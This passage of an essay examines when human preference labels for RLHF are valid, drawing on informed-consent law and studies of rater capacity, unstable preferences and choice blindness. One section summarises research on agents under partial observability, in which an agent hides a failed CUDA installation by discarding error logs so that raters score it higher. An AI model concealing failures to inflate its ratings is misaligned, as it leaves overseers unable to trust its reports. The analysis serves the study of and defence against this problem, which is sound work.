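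The best reply to the objection is that people who can't judge whether an answer is true can still be the authority on what they like. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska makes a similar point about people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease. Many can no longer follow the facts well enough to choose a treatment, but they still value things, and she thinks their carers should help them pursue what they value. Likewise, a rater who can't tell whether answer A is safe can still say that answer B sounds cold to her, and a pharmacist can't correct her about that.

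This reply works for questions of taste but not for an overall label, which mixes taste with truth. Even the separate judgments that Coyne recommends may not keep the two fully apart. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant but also marked more factual errors in them, although they were instructed to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Taste can also depend on belief, since a patient may like answer A only because she thinks it is true. A developer can reduce this problem by removing the factual errors from both answers before asking about warmth.

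When raters represent the public, a knowledge test is too much like a literacy test for voters. The developer should explain the issue to them instead, and exclude only those who still can't follow the question.

### Building the checks into collection

A qualification test should use the same kind of material as the job. After a few sample pairs, the developer can adapt the clinicians' questions by asking the rater to explain each answer in her own words, say what would happen to someone who followed it, and give a reason for her choice. Passing on medical questions shouldn't qualify her for programming. Appelbaum advises assessing patients at least twice, at different times, before concluding that they lack capacity. A rater who fails on a bad day could also have a second try.

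Pairs with known answers can test judges' ability as they work, but only if the pairs are hard enough. Hosking and colleagues' attention checks caught people who weren't reading, but the crowdworkers who passed still missed most of the factual errors. The known pairs should include confident, well-written mistakes. They should also come from the latest version of the model, because Wen and colleagues' judges were much worse at evaluating answers from a model after RLHF than from the same model before it.

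Some questions have no known answers to check raters against. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team labeled 90 items from astronomy, and their agreement had a kappa of only 0.17. Two leading AI models agreed more, with a kappa of 0.60, but that may be because they share the same habits. A developer in this position can't tell which raters are capable, and should first find out whether the question is clear enough for anyone to answer.

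Time records are useful, but speed alone is a poor guide. Abdulmumin and colleagues' students became more than twice as fast at labeling, but their speed had no meaningful association with agreement. Agreement depended much more on when they worked. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labeled within the same minute and 0.65 for those they labeled more than a day apart. The 0.98 may be so high because students working at the same moment were talking to each other. A developer should record when each session started, how long the runs of identical labels were, and whether the rater ran out of time. Showing the rater an early pair again near the end of a long session checks for tiredness more directly, although it won't catch a mistake she makes both times.

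## Adequate information about the answer and its consequences

A rater can be rested, qualified and under no pressure, and still choose badly because nobody told her something. Patients are in the same position, and since no doctor can tell a patient everything, courts have had to decide how much is enough. They have three standards to choose from:

- The professional standard requires a doctor to disclose what other competent doctors think a patient should be told.
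- The reasonable-patient standard, which *Canterbury* adopted, requires whatever a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant.
- The subjective standard requires whatever this particular patient would consider significant.

Hall (2024) reports in *Informed Consent in the Restatement of Medical Malpractice* that the highest courts of US states split almost evenly between the professional and reasonable-patient standards. In *Canterbury*, the D.C. Circuit rejected a subjective standard because doctors would have to guess what each patient thinks is important.

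The UK Supreme Court combined the reasonable-patient and subjective standards in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor didn't mention the risk because she believed most women who knew about it would ask for a caesarean. The court held that the doctor should have told her. It defined a risk as "material" if the risk meets the reasonable-patient standard, or if the doctor knows or should know that this patient would probably attach significance to it.

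No fixed percentage determines whether a risk is material. A very small chance of death may be significant, while a doctor need not mention dangers everybody knows about, such as infection after surgery.

The professional standard is nearly useless for labels, because if AI companies usually tell raters very little, a developer could meet it by doing the same. The reasonable-person standard suits instructions that thousands of raters will read, and the subjective standard suits a user whose circumstances the developer knows. Under either of these two standards, a fact is material if it would probably change the person's judgment by giving them a reason to prefer one answer. The name of the company that made each chatbot might change the person's judgment, but it usually doesn't give them such a reason.

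### Telling people is not enough

The review *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* pooled studies of people who had agreed to take part in research. About 76% understood that they could withdraw at any time and 67% understood the risks and side effects, but only 55% could name at least one risk. Another review, *The reality of informed consent*, concluded that only a small minority clearly understood every aspect of what they had agreed to.

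Hall explains that a doctor's legal liability depends on reasonable efforts to convey the information, because courts can't fairly demand that every patient understand it. An AI developer needs a stricter standard, because a label from a rater who misread the instructions isn't valid evidence of the rater's preference, even if the instructions were clear. But a specialist who already knows the facts doesn't need an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on informed consent also points out that listing every serious risk can make a consent form so long that people understand less of it.

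### What a judge may not know

The facts that a judge of AI output may lack fall into three groups, and each affects the label differently.

| Missing facts | Example | What the label then reflects |
|---|---|---|
| About the answer | Whether it is true, or what the model did out of sight | A preference between how the two answers look |
| About its consequences | What happens to a patient who stops her tablets | A preference mixed with a prediction |
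| About how the developer will use the label | Whether the model will give similar answers to other people | A preference about a different question |

Some gaps in a rater's knowledge don't matter. She doesn't need to know how many parameters a model has, and she needs to know about relapse only if the developer wants her to judge more than which answer sounds warmer.

When a rater doesn't know how her judgment will be used, the gap is easy to overlook because she may have understood both answers perfectly. Suppose the patient in the antibiotics case mentions that she is seeing her doctor this afternoon. A rater who thinks she is judging only that conversation might reasonably choose A, since the doctor will correct any mistake. If the rater knew that the model would learn from her choice to reassure patients who have no appointment, she might choose B.

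### An agent that hides an error

A person judging a chatbot can see its whole answer, but an AI agent takes actions such as running programs or booking travel, and much of that work is hidden from the person judging it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) call this partial observability in *When Your AIs Deceive You* and analyze its effects on RLHF.

In their main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The rater sees only a log. If the second installation fails, an honest agent leaves the error message in the log. But the agent can instead write its command so that error messages are discarded. The log then looks the same as if the agent had stopped after installing the driver.

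The table uses their values, with a penalty of 1 point for hiding an error. It assumes that a rater who sees nothing about CUDA thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried.

| What the agent did after installing the driver | True value | Value to a rater who sees only the log |
|---|---|---|
| Installed CUDA successfully | 11 | 11 |
| Stopped | 1 | -0.2 |
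| Failed and reported it | -4 | -4 |
| Failed and hid it | -5 | -0.2 |

The rater can't distinguish stopping from hiding, so she gives both the same expected value, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (-5) = -0.2. She therefore puts the hidden failure 3.8 points above the reported one, although it is 1 point worse. By the Bradley-Terry formula, she would prefer the agent that hid its error about 98% of the time, compared with about 27% if she could see everything.

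If the installation works half the time, an agent that reports failures earns an average of 3.5 points, and the rater scores it correctly. An agent that hides failures earns an average of 3, but the rater believes it earns 5.4. Because RLHF trains on the rater's judgments, it will teach the agent to hide failures.

The rater doesn't have to be especially gullible for this to happen. If p is the probability she gives to a hidden failure and r is the penalty for hiding, concealment looks better than an honest report whenever:

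p < 5/(5 + r)

With a penalty of 1, she would have to be more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure before honesty paid.

A rater's suspicion can also distort training. Suppose the installation would succeed only 10% of the time, and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failed attempt. The agent's best choice is to stop after the driver, which is worth 1 point. But stopping there leaves a silent log, which the rater values at -4.4, while trying the installation and reporting the result averages -2.5. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail.

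Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation, where the agent looks better because the rater overestimates it more. The second is overjustification, where the agent gives up real value to stop the rater underestimating it. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work she did, leaving no time to plan the next step. They prove that if the same events always produce the same log, an agent that looks best without being best must be doing at least one of the two.

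### When more labels don't help

Collecting more labels won't average out the error if every rater sees the same incomplete log and the training method assumes that they saw everything. A million labels would only give a more precise estimate of the value these raters place on a silent log, which is -0.2.

The developer could instead build the raters' limited view into the training method, but he would need to know what they saw and how likely they thought each explanation was. Even then, the labels may fit several different sets of values. For example, a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent discarded error messages. If raters think the two cases are equally likely, they might value both at 11, or they might value a success at 1 when the agent keeps error messages and 21 when it discards them. The average is 11 either way, so both sets of values predict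 the same labels, but an agent trained on the second set would always discard its error messages.

Lang and colleagues state the general condition with two matrices. B converts the values of complete sequences of events into the values raters expect when they see each log. Γ converts the values of individual states, such as "CUDA installed", into the values of complete sequences. Unlimited labels identify the raters' values, up to a constant that makes no difference to training, only if:

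ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

The condition is that any change in the values of individual states must change at least one of the raters' expectations. It fails in the CUDA example, because replacing the values 11 and 11 with 1 and 21 leaves every expectation the same. It holds in another of the paper's examples, where labels are enough if the developer models the raters' beliefs correctly. Small mistakes about those beliefs then cause only small mistakes about values.

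The team tested this correction in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had learned the wrong behavior. The correction found the best behavior in three, one of them by luck. The researchers knew their artificial raters' beliefs exactly, but no developer will know real raters' beliefs that precisely. Where the condition fails, the developer needs to show raters something new, such as the full record of what the agent did.

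### Beliefs about what the model can do

Raters also have beliefs about the model. A rater might compare two clips of a self-driving car, one where it takes a short road along the edge of a cliff and one where it takes a longer road inland. Both trips end safely. A rater who thinks the car drives very well may prefer the short road, while one who thinks it drives clumsily may prefer the long road, even if they weigh speed against safety in the same way.

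Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe such judgments with a variant of the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = 1/(1 + exp(-α(A1 - A2)))

A1 and A2 are the sums of the advantages of the actions in each clip, with later actions counting for less. An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the car would do on average in the same situation. The rater works this out from how she imagines the car will drive, which may not be how it really drives. The number α measures how consistently she picks the clip with the higher total.

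The ideal belief, in their theory, is one that leads her to give the labels that train the best car possible from the available clips. That isn't always a belief that the car drives perfectly. If she misjudges the value of one action by δ, they prove that the trained car's expected total reward falls short of the best achievable by at most:

δ/(1 - γ)

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. With γ at 0.9, a mistake of 2 points leads to a loss of at most 20 points. The proof assumes comparisons of single actions, perfectly consistent labels, and a car that follows all of them. Misjudging two rival actions in opposite directions could lead to a loss up to twice as large.

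In a simulation, an agent crossed a grid with dangerous squares and made random moves at one of four rates. At three of those rates, training worked best when the simulated rater had an accurate belief about the rate. The agent that moved randomly 10% of the time did better when the rater assumed it never moved randomly.

For the human study, researchers recruited 259 people to compare clips from a driving simulator. Some first watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and others watched no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in each pair showed legal driving, but one was faster and the other more cautious. After attention checks, the researchers analyzed answers from 46 people in each group, using only answers given with extreme confidence.

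People who had watched the crash chose cautious driving more often than people who had watched the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. Still, the two groups chose differently after a single short video that didn't change the clips they were judging. In a conversation about antibiotics, a rater might similarly accept A because they expect the chatbot to mention relapse in its next message.

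### Judgments after the outcome

Another approach is to collect feedback after people know what happened. *RLHS* (Liang et al.) distinguishes foresight value, which depends on what a person predicts after reading an answer, from hindsight value, which depends on what follows. A chatbot can raise foresight value by making someone too optimistic. Feedback given after a simulated outcome removes the incentive to do this, because the simulator doesn't use the chatbot's claims, so exaggerating can't improve the outcome.

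One study tested two trained shopping assistants on 200 people. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but had to ask the assistant about the products' features. People rated the assistant out of 5 after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Assistant trained on | First rating | Second rating | Buyers who returned the item |
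|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Feedback after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

From the first ratings, a developer would have concluded that the two assistants were equally good. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, those ratings also did not correlate significantly with whether people got what they needed.

Shopping is an easy case because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, but medical outcomes depend partly on luck. Suppose answer A tells a patient to stop her tablets early, and 10% of patients who do so relapse. If each rater sees one simulated patient who followed A, nine in ten will see her recover and may conclude that A was good advice. The rest will see a relapse and may judge A too harshly. Courts worry about the same bias. The D.C. Circuit judged a doctor's disclosure by what he could have known beforehand, and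 Hall warns that regret over a bad outcome makes a different treatment look better than it was. When outcomes are uncertain, a developer should tell raters how often each one happens or show them many cases in realistic proportions.

Asking people in advance what they will care about isn't a good substitute. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 people who handle a lot of email at work compared pairs of imaginary situations and chose the one in which they would rather have AI draft the reply. The situations varied in urgency, the effort of writing a reply, the sender's importance, and whether the request was routine. After 15 choices each, people ranked these four factors by importance.

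People ranked urgency first among the four factors, but it had almost no relation to their choices. Effort had the strongest relation. A rule that weighted the factors according to people's rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, which was worse than weighting all four equally (58.9%). A rule that used weights derived from the choices themselves predicted 61.3%.

The gap is real but modest. Effort ranked a close second to urgency, with an average rank of 2.18 against 2.06, and the most successful rule used weights derived from the data it was predicting. Participants also never received a draft, so the study compares their choices only with what they thought had driven those choices. It gives good reason to ask about specific cases instead of general priorities, but it can't show that people would have stood by their choices after using the help.

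### Can a judge ever know enough?

Adequate information is an achievable standard because it covers only the material facts, not every consequence of an answer, which nobody knows. The D.C. Circuit likewise refused to require "full" disclosure. In the antibiotics case, a rater needs a few facts about relapse and about the patient but doesn't need to be trained in microbiology.

Choosing those facts lets the developer influence the labels, though. If he tells raters about relapse but not the upset stomach, he will get more labels for B, and he may mistake his own opinion for theirs. He can guard against this by asking people who favor different answers to list the facts they consider material, and showing raters both lists.

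A harder objection is that information may change the preference it was supposed to reveal. Often this is harmless. A rater who switches from A to B after learning about relapse may have wanted the patient to get well all along, in which case the fact changed only her choice of means.

Sometimes information changes what a person cares about. A rater who watches a distressing film about sepsis may start to value safety far above comfort. Living through an outcome can have a larger effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses transformative experiences, which change a person's core preferences in ways she can't fully understand beforehand. After a frightening relapse, a patient may sincerely say she would have put up with any side effect to avoid it, but the woman who wrote to the chatbot might have disagreed just as sincerely.

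There may be no neutral way to decide which of a person's two judgments the label should represent. A developer can at least keep both, along with what the person knew when she made each. The developer can also present the same facts in a plain version and a vivid one. If only the vivid version changes people's judgments, the facts alone probably didn't cause the change.

### Informing the people who judge

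To judge an agent's answer, raters need its sources and a record of the actions that produced it. Software outside the agent's control should keep that record, since an agent that writes its own log can leave things out. The full record may be too long to read. The UK Supreme Court said that a doctor doesn't fulfill her duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information", and a rater given a 3,000-line log has the same problem as that patient. A program could put errors, deleted files and failed commands at the top, with the rest available below.

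Reading full records takes a long time, but the developer doesn't need it for every label. He can give a random sample of pairs to two groups, one that sees the usual display and one that has time to study the full records. In the CUDA example, 98% of the first group and 27% of the second would prefer the agent that hid its error. A gap close to that size would mean that the usual display leaves out something important.

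The instructions should also state what the label is for. "Choose the answer you would want this chatbot to give to people in similar situations" is a different question from "Which answer do you like?" Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the model's known limitations, or regularly showing them how the current version behaves. However, a rater who knows how the labels will be used and thinks chatbots are too cautious may pick the bolder answer every time to push the model in that direction. The developer could test for this by giving some raters a fuller explanation than others and comparing their labels.

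A few comprehension questions can show whether a rater has understood the information. They should cover the material facts, such as what might happen if the patient stops taking her tablets, and come before the rater chooses, so that any misunderstanding can be corrected first. If the rater gets a question wrong, the developer can explain again, as a good doctor would, and record that the rater needed help. If most raters get the same question wrong, the explanation is probably at fault.

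Finally, developers can follow up with some users later. A week after the conversation, the patient could say whether she finished the course, how she is, and whether she would still approve of the answer. Many people won't reply, and those who became ill may be more likely to complain or less able to respond, so developers should report how many replied and contact some of those who didn't. They should also keep the patient's first judgment alongside her later one, because "perfect, thanks" still records how she felt at the time.

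## Preferences that are formed while answering

Suppose two answers both tell the patient to keep taking her tablets, but one opens with sympathy about her upset stomach and the other opens with the instruction. A pharmacist who has all the facts and is under no pressure picks the sympathetic one. She had never thought about how a chatbot should begin such a message. If she had read the other answer first, she might have admired its directness and picked it instead.

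Her choice meets all the conditions borrowed from informed consent, yet she may have had no preference until someone asked. Social scientists call an answer a non-attitude if the person has no view on the matter, and a constructed preference if the person forms the preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind.

### Survey answers without opinions

The idea of a non-attitude comes from political surveys. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Converse (1964) studied a survey in which interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side twice in a row, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had flipped a coin.

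Answers from four years earlier predicted people's latest answers as well as answers from two years earlier did. If opinions had been drifting, the older answers should have predicted them less well. Converse concluded that the public consisted mostly of two groups: people whose opinion never changed, and people who answered at random each time. This "black and white" model fit almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electric power, with fewer than 20% of people in the stable group. It fit the other questions somewhat less well, probably because a few people really had changed their minds.

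If the model held for a typical question, 30% of people would have a fixed opinion and the other 70% would match their earlier answer half the time, so 65% of people would give the same answer twice. Asking again doesn't reliably identify the people who are guessing. A quarter of them would give the same answer in three interviews by chance, and they would make up 37% of everyone who gave the same answer all three times.

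Badly written questions might also have made the answers unstable. To check this, Converse looked for people who had brought up an issue themselves elsewhere in the interview. Their answers on that issue were substantially more stable, so the same question worked for people who already cared about it. A developer therefore can't call a question reliable without knowing who will answer it. Some raters may answer "Which reply is more respectful of the user's religion?" consistently, while others answer at random.

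### Answers that depend on the question

Random answers favor neither side, but Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found answers that changed in a predictable direction. They asked 173 male students to choose between pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

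Someone who prefers the safer bet should ask more to sell it. But 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Students who reversed had reported preferences just as strong as those of students who didn't, so they weren't indifferent when they chose.

Carelessness can't explain the pattern either. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to fit a model in which everyone has one true preference and makes random mistakes, at different rates when choosing and when pricing. No combination of rates fit the data, and the closest version predicted that both kinds of reversal would be equally common. Instead, students chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher 42.5% of the time, and did the opposite only 3.1% of the time.

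They attribute this to people processing the same facts differently in the two tasks. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust downward, usually by too little, so a $16 prize leads to a high price. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and give more weight to the chance of winning.

Money and repetition reduced the effect without removing it. Fourteen men played the bets for real money, made every decision three times, and heard their earlier answers before the final round. Eleven of them still reversed at least once. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one of these students, who had chosen the safer bet all three times. He had priced it at 400 points each time, but had priced the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550. He would have seemed consistent if they had tested only his choices or only his prices.

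People who rate AI answers could also change their preference depending on how the answers are shown. A rater might give answer A a high score for its warmth when she sees it alone, then prefer B when she sees the two side by side and notices that A lacks a warning. Developers sometimes convert ratings into comparisons, which assumes that she would have given the same verdict either way.

Wording can have as large an effect as the type of task. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 people to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people and to choose between two programs to fight it. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% chose the certain program. A second group had the same options, but read that 400 people would die under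 the certain program, and only 22% chose it. Each person read only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but if the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the people would have answered differently with the other wording.

Wording of this kind is an elicitation condition, a feature of how someone asks for a judgment and not of the options being judged. Order and time limits are also elicitation conditions. In the antibiotics case, a developer could tell raters that 90% of patients who stop early stay well, or that 10% relapse. Raters might favor A after the first version and B after the second. If the two phrasings appeared in the chatbot's answers instead, they would be part of what raters were judging.

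Even a number with no connection to the question can influence the answer. In a 2003 experiment, the economists Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked business students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the most they would pay. The fifth of the students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Nearly all of them valued the keyboard above a cheaper trackball, so their prices were sensible relative to each other even though the level was arbitrary. A rater's scores from 1 to 7 might work the same way, with the first few answers setting the level for later scores.

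### Three explanations for an unstable label

When a person gives conflicting labels, a developer needs to know whether that person had no view, formed a different view each time, or had a steady view that the labeling form didn't record.

| What lies behind the label | If she answers the same question again | If the wording or format changes |
|---|---|---|
| A non-attitude | Her answer varies at random | Her answer varies at random |
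| A constructed preference | She often gives the same answer | Her answer shifts in a predictable direction |
| A stable preference, badly measured | It depends on what went wrong | A clearer question brings out her view |

Ghafouri and colleagues write θ for a rater's preference between two answers, which can be 0, 1 or ∅, where ∅ means she has none. Her response to item x under conditions c is r(x, c). A developer who records a single r can't tell whether θ influenced it. The notation has no separate value for a constructed preference, but it could represent one if θ depended on c. The student with the bets would then have one θ for choosing and another for pricing.

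A rater with a non-attitude has no preference that could vary, so her label fails the test of validity. If she constructs a preference while answering, her label passes if the developer only wants to know what she liked at that moment, but may fail if he wants to know what she would like next week. A label also fails when the form measures a stable preference badly, but a better form can correct this.

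These categories overlap in practice. A rater with no opinion about greetings may still follow a cue, such as which reply is longer, and her answers will then shift as predictably as those of a rater with a constructed preference.

### Does experience uncover preferences?

Some economists are more optimistic. According to Charles Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, people do have consistent preferences but need practice, incentives and feedback to discover them. On this view, people answer unfamiliar questions impulsively at first, and their answers reflect what they really want only after they have some experience.

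Preference reversals were an early test of this kind of view. Loomes and Pogrebna (2015), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, recount that in 1979 Plott and David Grether expected stronger incentives and stricter controls to remove most of the effect, but it persisted. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated their study in Las Vegas and found that casino patrons also reversed their preferences and used different strategies for choosing and for pricing. Plott's defenders could reply that gamblers choose which bets to play but almost never sell one, so they had no practice at pricing.

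Loomes and Pogrebna's own experiments provide better support for him. They had 101 people choose between a 70% chance of £15 and a 30% chance of £40. These people also chose between each bet and nine sure amounts from £4 to £12, facing each choice four times in mixed order. They wavered, but they sensibly took the riskier bet less often as the sure amount rose, from 79% of the time at £4 to 50% at £7 and 9% at £12.

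From these choices, the researchers worked out what each bet was worth to each person. The median value was a little over £9 for the safer bet and £7 for the riskier one, and people chose the safer bet in 83% of direct comparisons, so the two measures agreed and classic reversals largely disappeared. But when the researchers asked the same people to state values directly, their answers showed a very strong pattern of reversals.

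This suggests that people can have fairly orderly preferences between bets but distort them when they name a price. This is encouraging for RLHF, which relies mostly on choices. But the bets differed only in prize and probability, while two chatbot answers can differ in truth, tone, length and much else, and a rater has to decide which of these matter.

The interviews after the 1971 study allow either interpretation. When the experimenters pointed out the inconsistency to 11 of the students, six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more changed only after hearing how someone could use their answers to keep taking points from them. These nine may have discovered what they had wanted all along, or they may have given in to a persistent experimenter. The other two insisted that their original answers showed their true feelings.

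Even if Plott is right, paid raters rarely get the kind of experience he describes. A rater who chooses between two answers about antibiotics never hears whether the patient relapsed, so her thousandth judgment may be no better informed than her first. Users get more feedback, since someone who asks for a program soon finds out whether it runs. Their experience may also come from the model itself. Kanwal and Tran point out that if people construct preferences by interacting with a system, the system helps produce the signals it is supposed to optimize.

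### Inconsistent scores in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people chat with language models and score the replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were from 0 to 100. Few datasets ask the same person the same thing twice, so they had to find near-repeats. They used a small language model to turn each prompt into a vector, then measured how closely pairs of vectors pointed in the same direction, with 1 meaning an exact match. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM but only 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated an identical prompt twice.

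A pair counted as inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by 15 points or more. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

The PRISM figure is hard to interpret because the pairs were matched by prompt, not by reply. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 had the same reply. In the other 71, the person gave different scores to different replies, as a rater should if one reply is better. In a much larger pool of pairs, the rate of inconsistency stayed between 54% and 55% whether the prompts were identical or only loosely similar (similarity 0.6). If unstable preferences caused most of the inconsistencies, identical prompts should have produced fewer of them. Differences between the replies are a simpler explanation.

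In PluriHarms, the 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that the prompts in four of those pairs were not equivalent. In one pair, the first prompt is about gaining the trust of children under 12 and the second is about gaining the trust of teenagers aged 14 to 16. A careful rater could well score these two prompts 15 points apart.

The three pairs they considered equivalent provide a fairer test. In about 29% of these 281 comparisons, the two scores differed by more than 15 points, and in 17% they differed by more than 30. In the most extreme case, one person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls. It is debatable whether these requests are equivalent, because the one about rapidly increasing reactivity while ignoring alarms sounds more like sabotage than the one about maximizing power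 output. On average, people scored the reactivity request 15 points higher. For two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart.

### The 44 repeated items

The strongest evidence comes from 44 pairs in PRISM where the same person scored the same reply to the same prompt, from the same model, at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these pairs into four types.

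| Type | Pairs | Example | One rater's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeats the user's message | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

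Three examples show the reasoning behind the types. A rater is unlikely to have a view about a routine greeting that would justify every score from 10 to 100. The reply about Kanye West, however, could seem balanced one day and evasive another. A rater who gave 47 to a reply that just repeated the question probably hadn't read it.

These cases show that individual scores can be very unstable, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens. The researchers started from inconsistent pairs, so we can't tell from the 44 cases how many repeated items received consistent scores. The cases also cover fewer than 44 distinct items, since three scores for one greeting count as three pairs.

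The percentages depend on how the researchers read each case. They chose a type by judging what kind of content it was, how good the reply was, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They classified all 18 pairs with generic content as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 with subjective, value-laden or task-based content. They take this as a sign that the types are meaningful, but it is mostly circular, because they had treated generic content as a reason to call something a non-attitude. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical.

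Another possible explanation for the greeting's scores is that the rater thought it was perfectly fine every time but didn't know what number "fine" should get. It could be 100 because nothing is wrong with the greeting, 50 because it is ordinary, or 10 because it contains no information. The rater's opinion would then have been stable, and the scores would have varied because the scale was bad. Asking whether the greeting was acceptable, yes or no, might have produced the same answer three times.

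Ghafouri and colleagues also consider whether the raters were inattentive. They argue that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and vary with wording and content. Inattention therefore probably doesn't explain every inconsistency, though it could still account for many of the 44 pairs.

Comparisons can be unstable too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, and 10 of them judged some of the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). When they had called one answer much better, they repeated the choice 74% of the time, compared with 59% when they had called it slightly better. These figures are rough because so few people repeated the task. The instability isn't due to guessing what somebody else wanted, since each person judged answers to their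 own questions.

### Raters who defend the answer they rejected

People can also fail to notice that a choice isn't theirs, which psychologists call choice blindness. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they had never made.

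Wu used a standard RLHF task to test whether people notice when the answer they chose is swapped for the one they rejected. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 data. After some choices, a new page showed one answer, labeled as the one they had chosen as better, and asked them to explain why. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of these 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

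One participant chose an answer that traced the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised that answer as specific and accurate.

This result doesn't show that the participants had no preference when they chose. Wu's software recorded each choice before making the swap, so the swap couldn't have changed the label. The participants may have had a preference and then forgotten which of the two unfamiliar texts they had picked, especially with only one on the screen. They may also have trusted the page more than their memory.

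The explanations contain some evidence of real preferences. In 69 of the 200 cases, the explanation fit the answer the participant had originally chosen, even though they were looking at the other one. In 42 cases it fit the swapped answer, and in 71 it was too vague to tell. Some participants also noticed the swapping without reporting it in their explanations. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that this wasn't the answer they had chosen, but nine people who never objected described the trick in a questionnaire afterward.

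Wu did not ask people to choose again, which would have tested whether their choices were stable, and left that to future work. Participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time, so they probably liked the two answers in many pairs about equally, and people are more likely to miss a swap between such answers.

The experiment is stronger evidence about explanations than about choices. This matters for methods that turn raters' explanations into principles, such as the one by Bell and colleagues. Wu's participants could give reasons for an answer they had rejected seconds or minutes earlier, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the reasons in it caused the choice. Collecting the reasons while both answers are still visible would at least prevent raters from mistaking the answer they rejected for the one they chose.

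### Is a 75% tendency a preference?

Defenders of RLHF can accept that a person's choices vary from one occasion to the next and still train on her labels. In a random utility model, each answer has a fixed value to a person plus a random fluctuation, and she picks the answer with the higher total at the time. With a suitable distribution of fluctuations, this gives the Bradley-Terry formula. In this model, a rater who would pick answer A over answer B on 75% of occasions has a weak preference for A, which a developer can measure and train on.

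Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat a constructed preference. Loomes and Pogrebna's results support it too, because people's choices between bets and sure amounts varied between occasions but followed an orderly pattern overall. A label is also useful evidence when the preference behind it is weak. If people who lean toward A pick it 75% of the time and people who lean toward B pick A 25% of the time, a label for A is three times as likely to come from a given person if they lean toward A than if they lean toward B.

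The difficulty is that developers usually see 75% of a group choosing A, not one person choosing it 75% of the time. Asking everyone twice can help to separate the possibilities, if the second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first:

| Who the raters are | Labels for A | Raters who give the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans toward A and picks it 75% of the time | 75% | 62.5% |
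| Half are certain of A, and half click at random | 75% | 75% |
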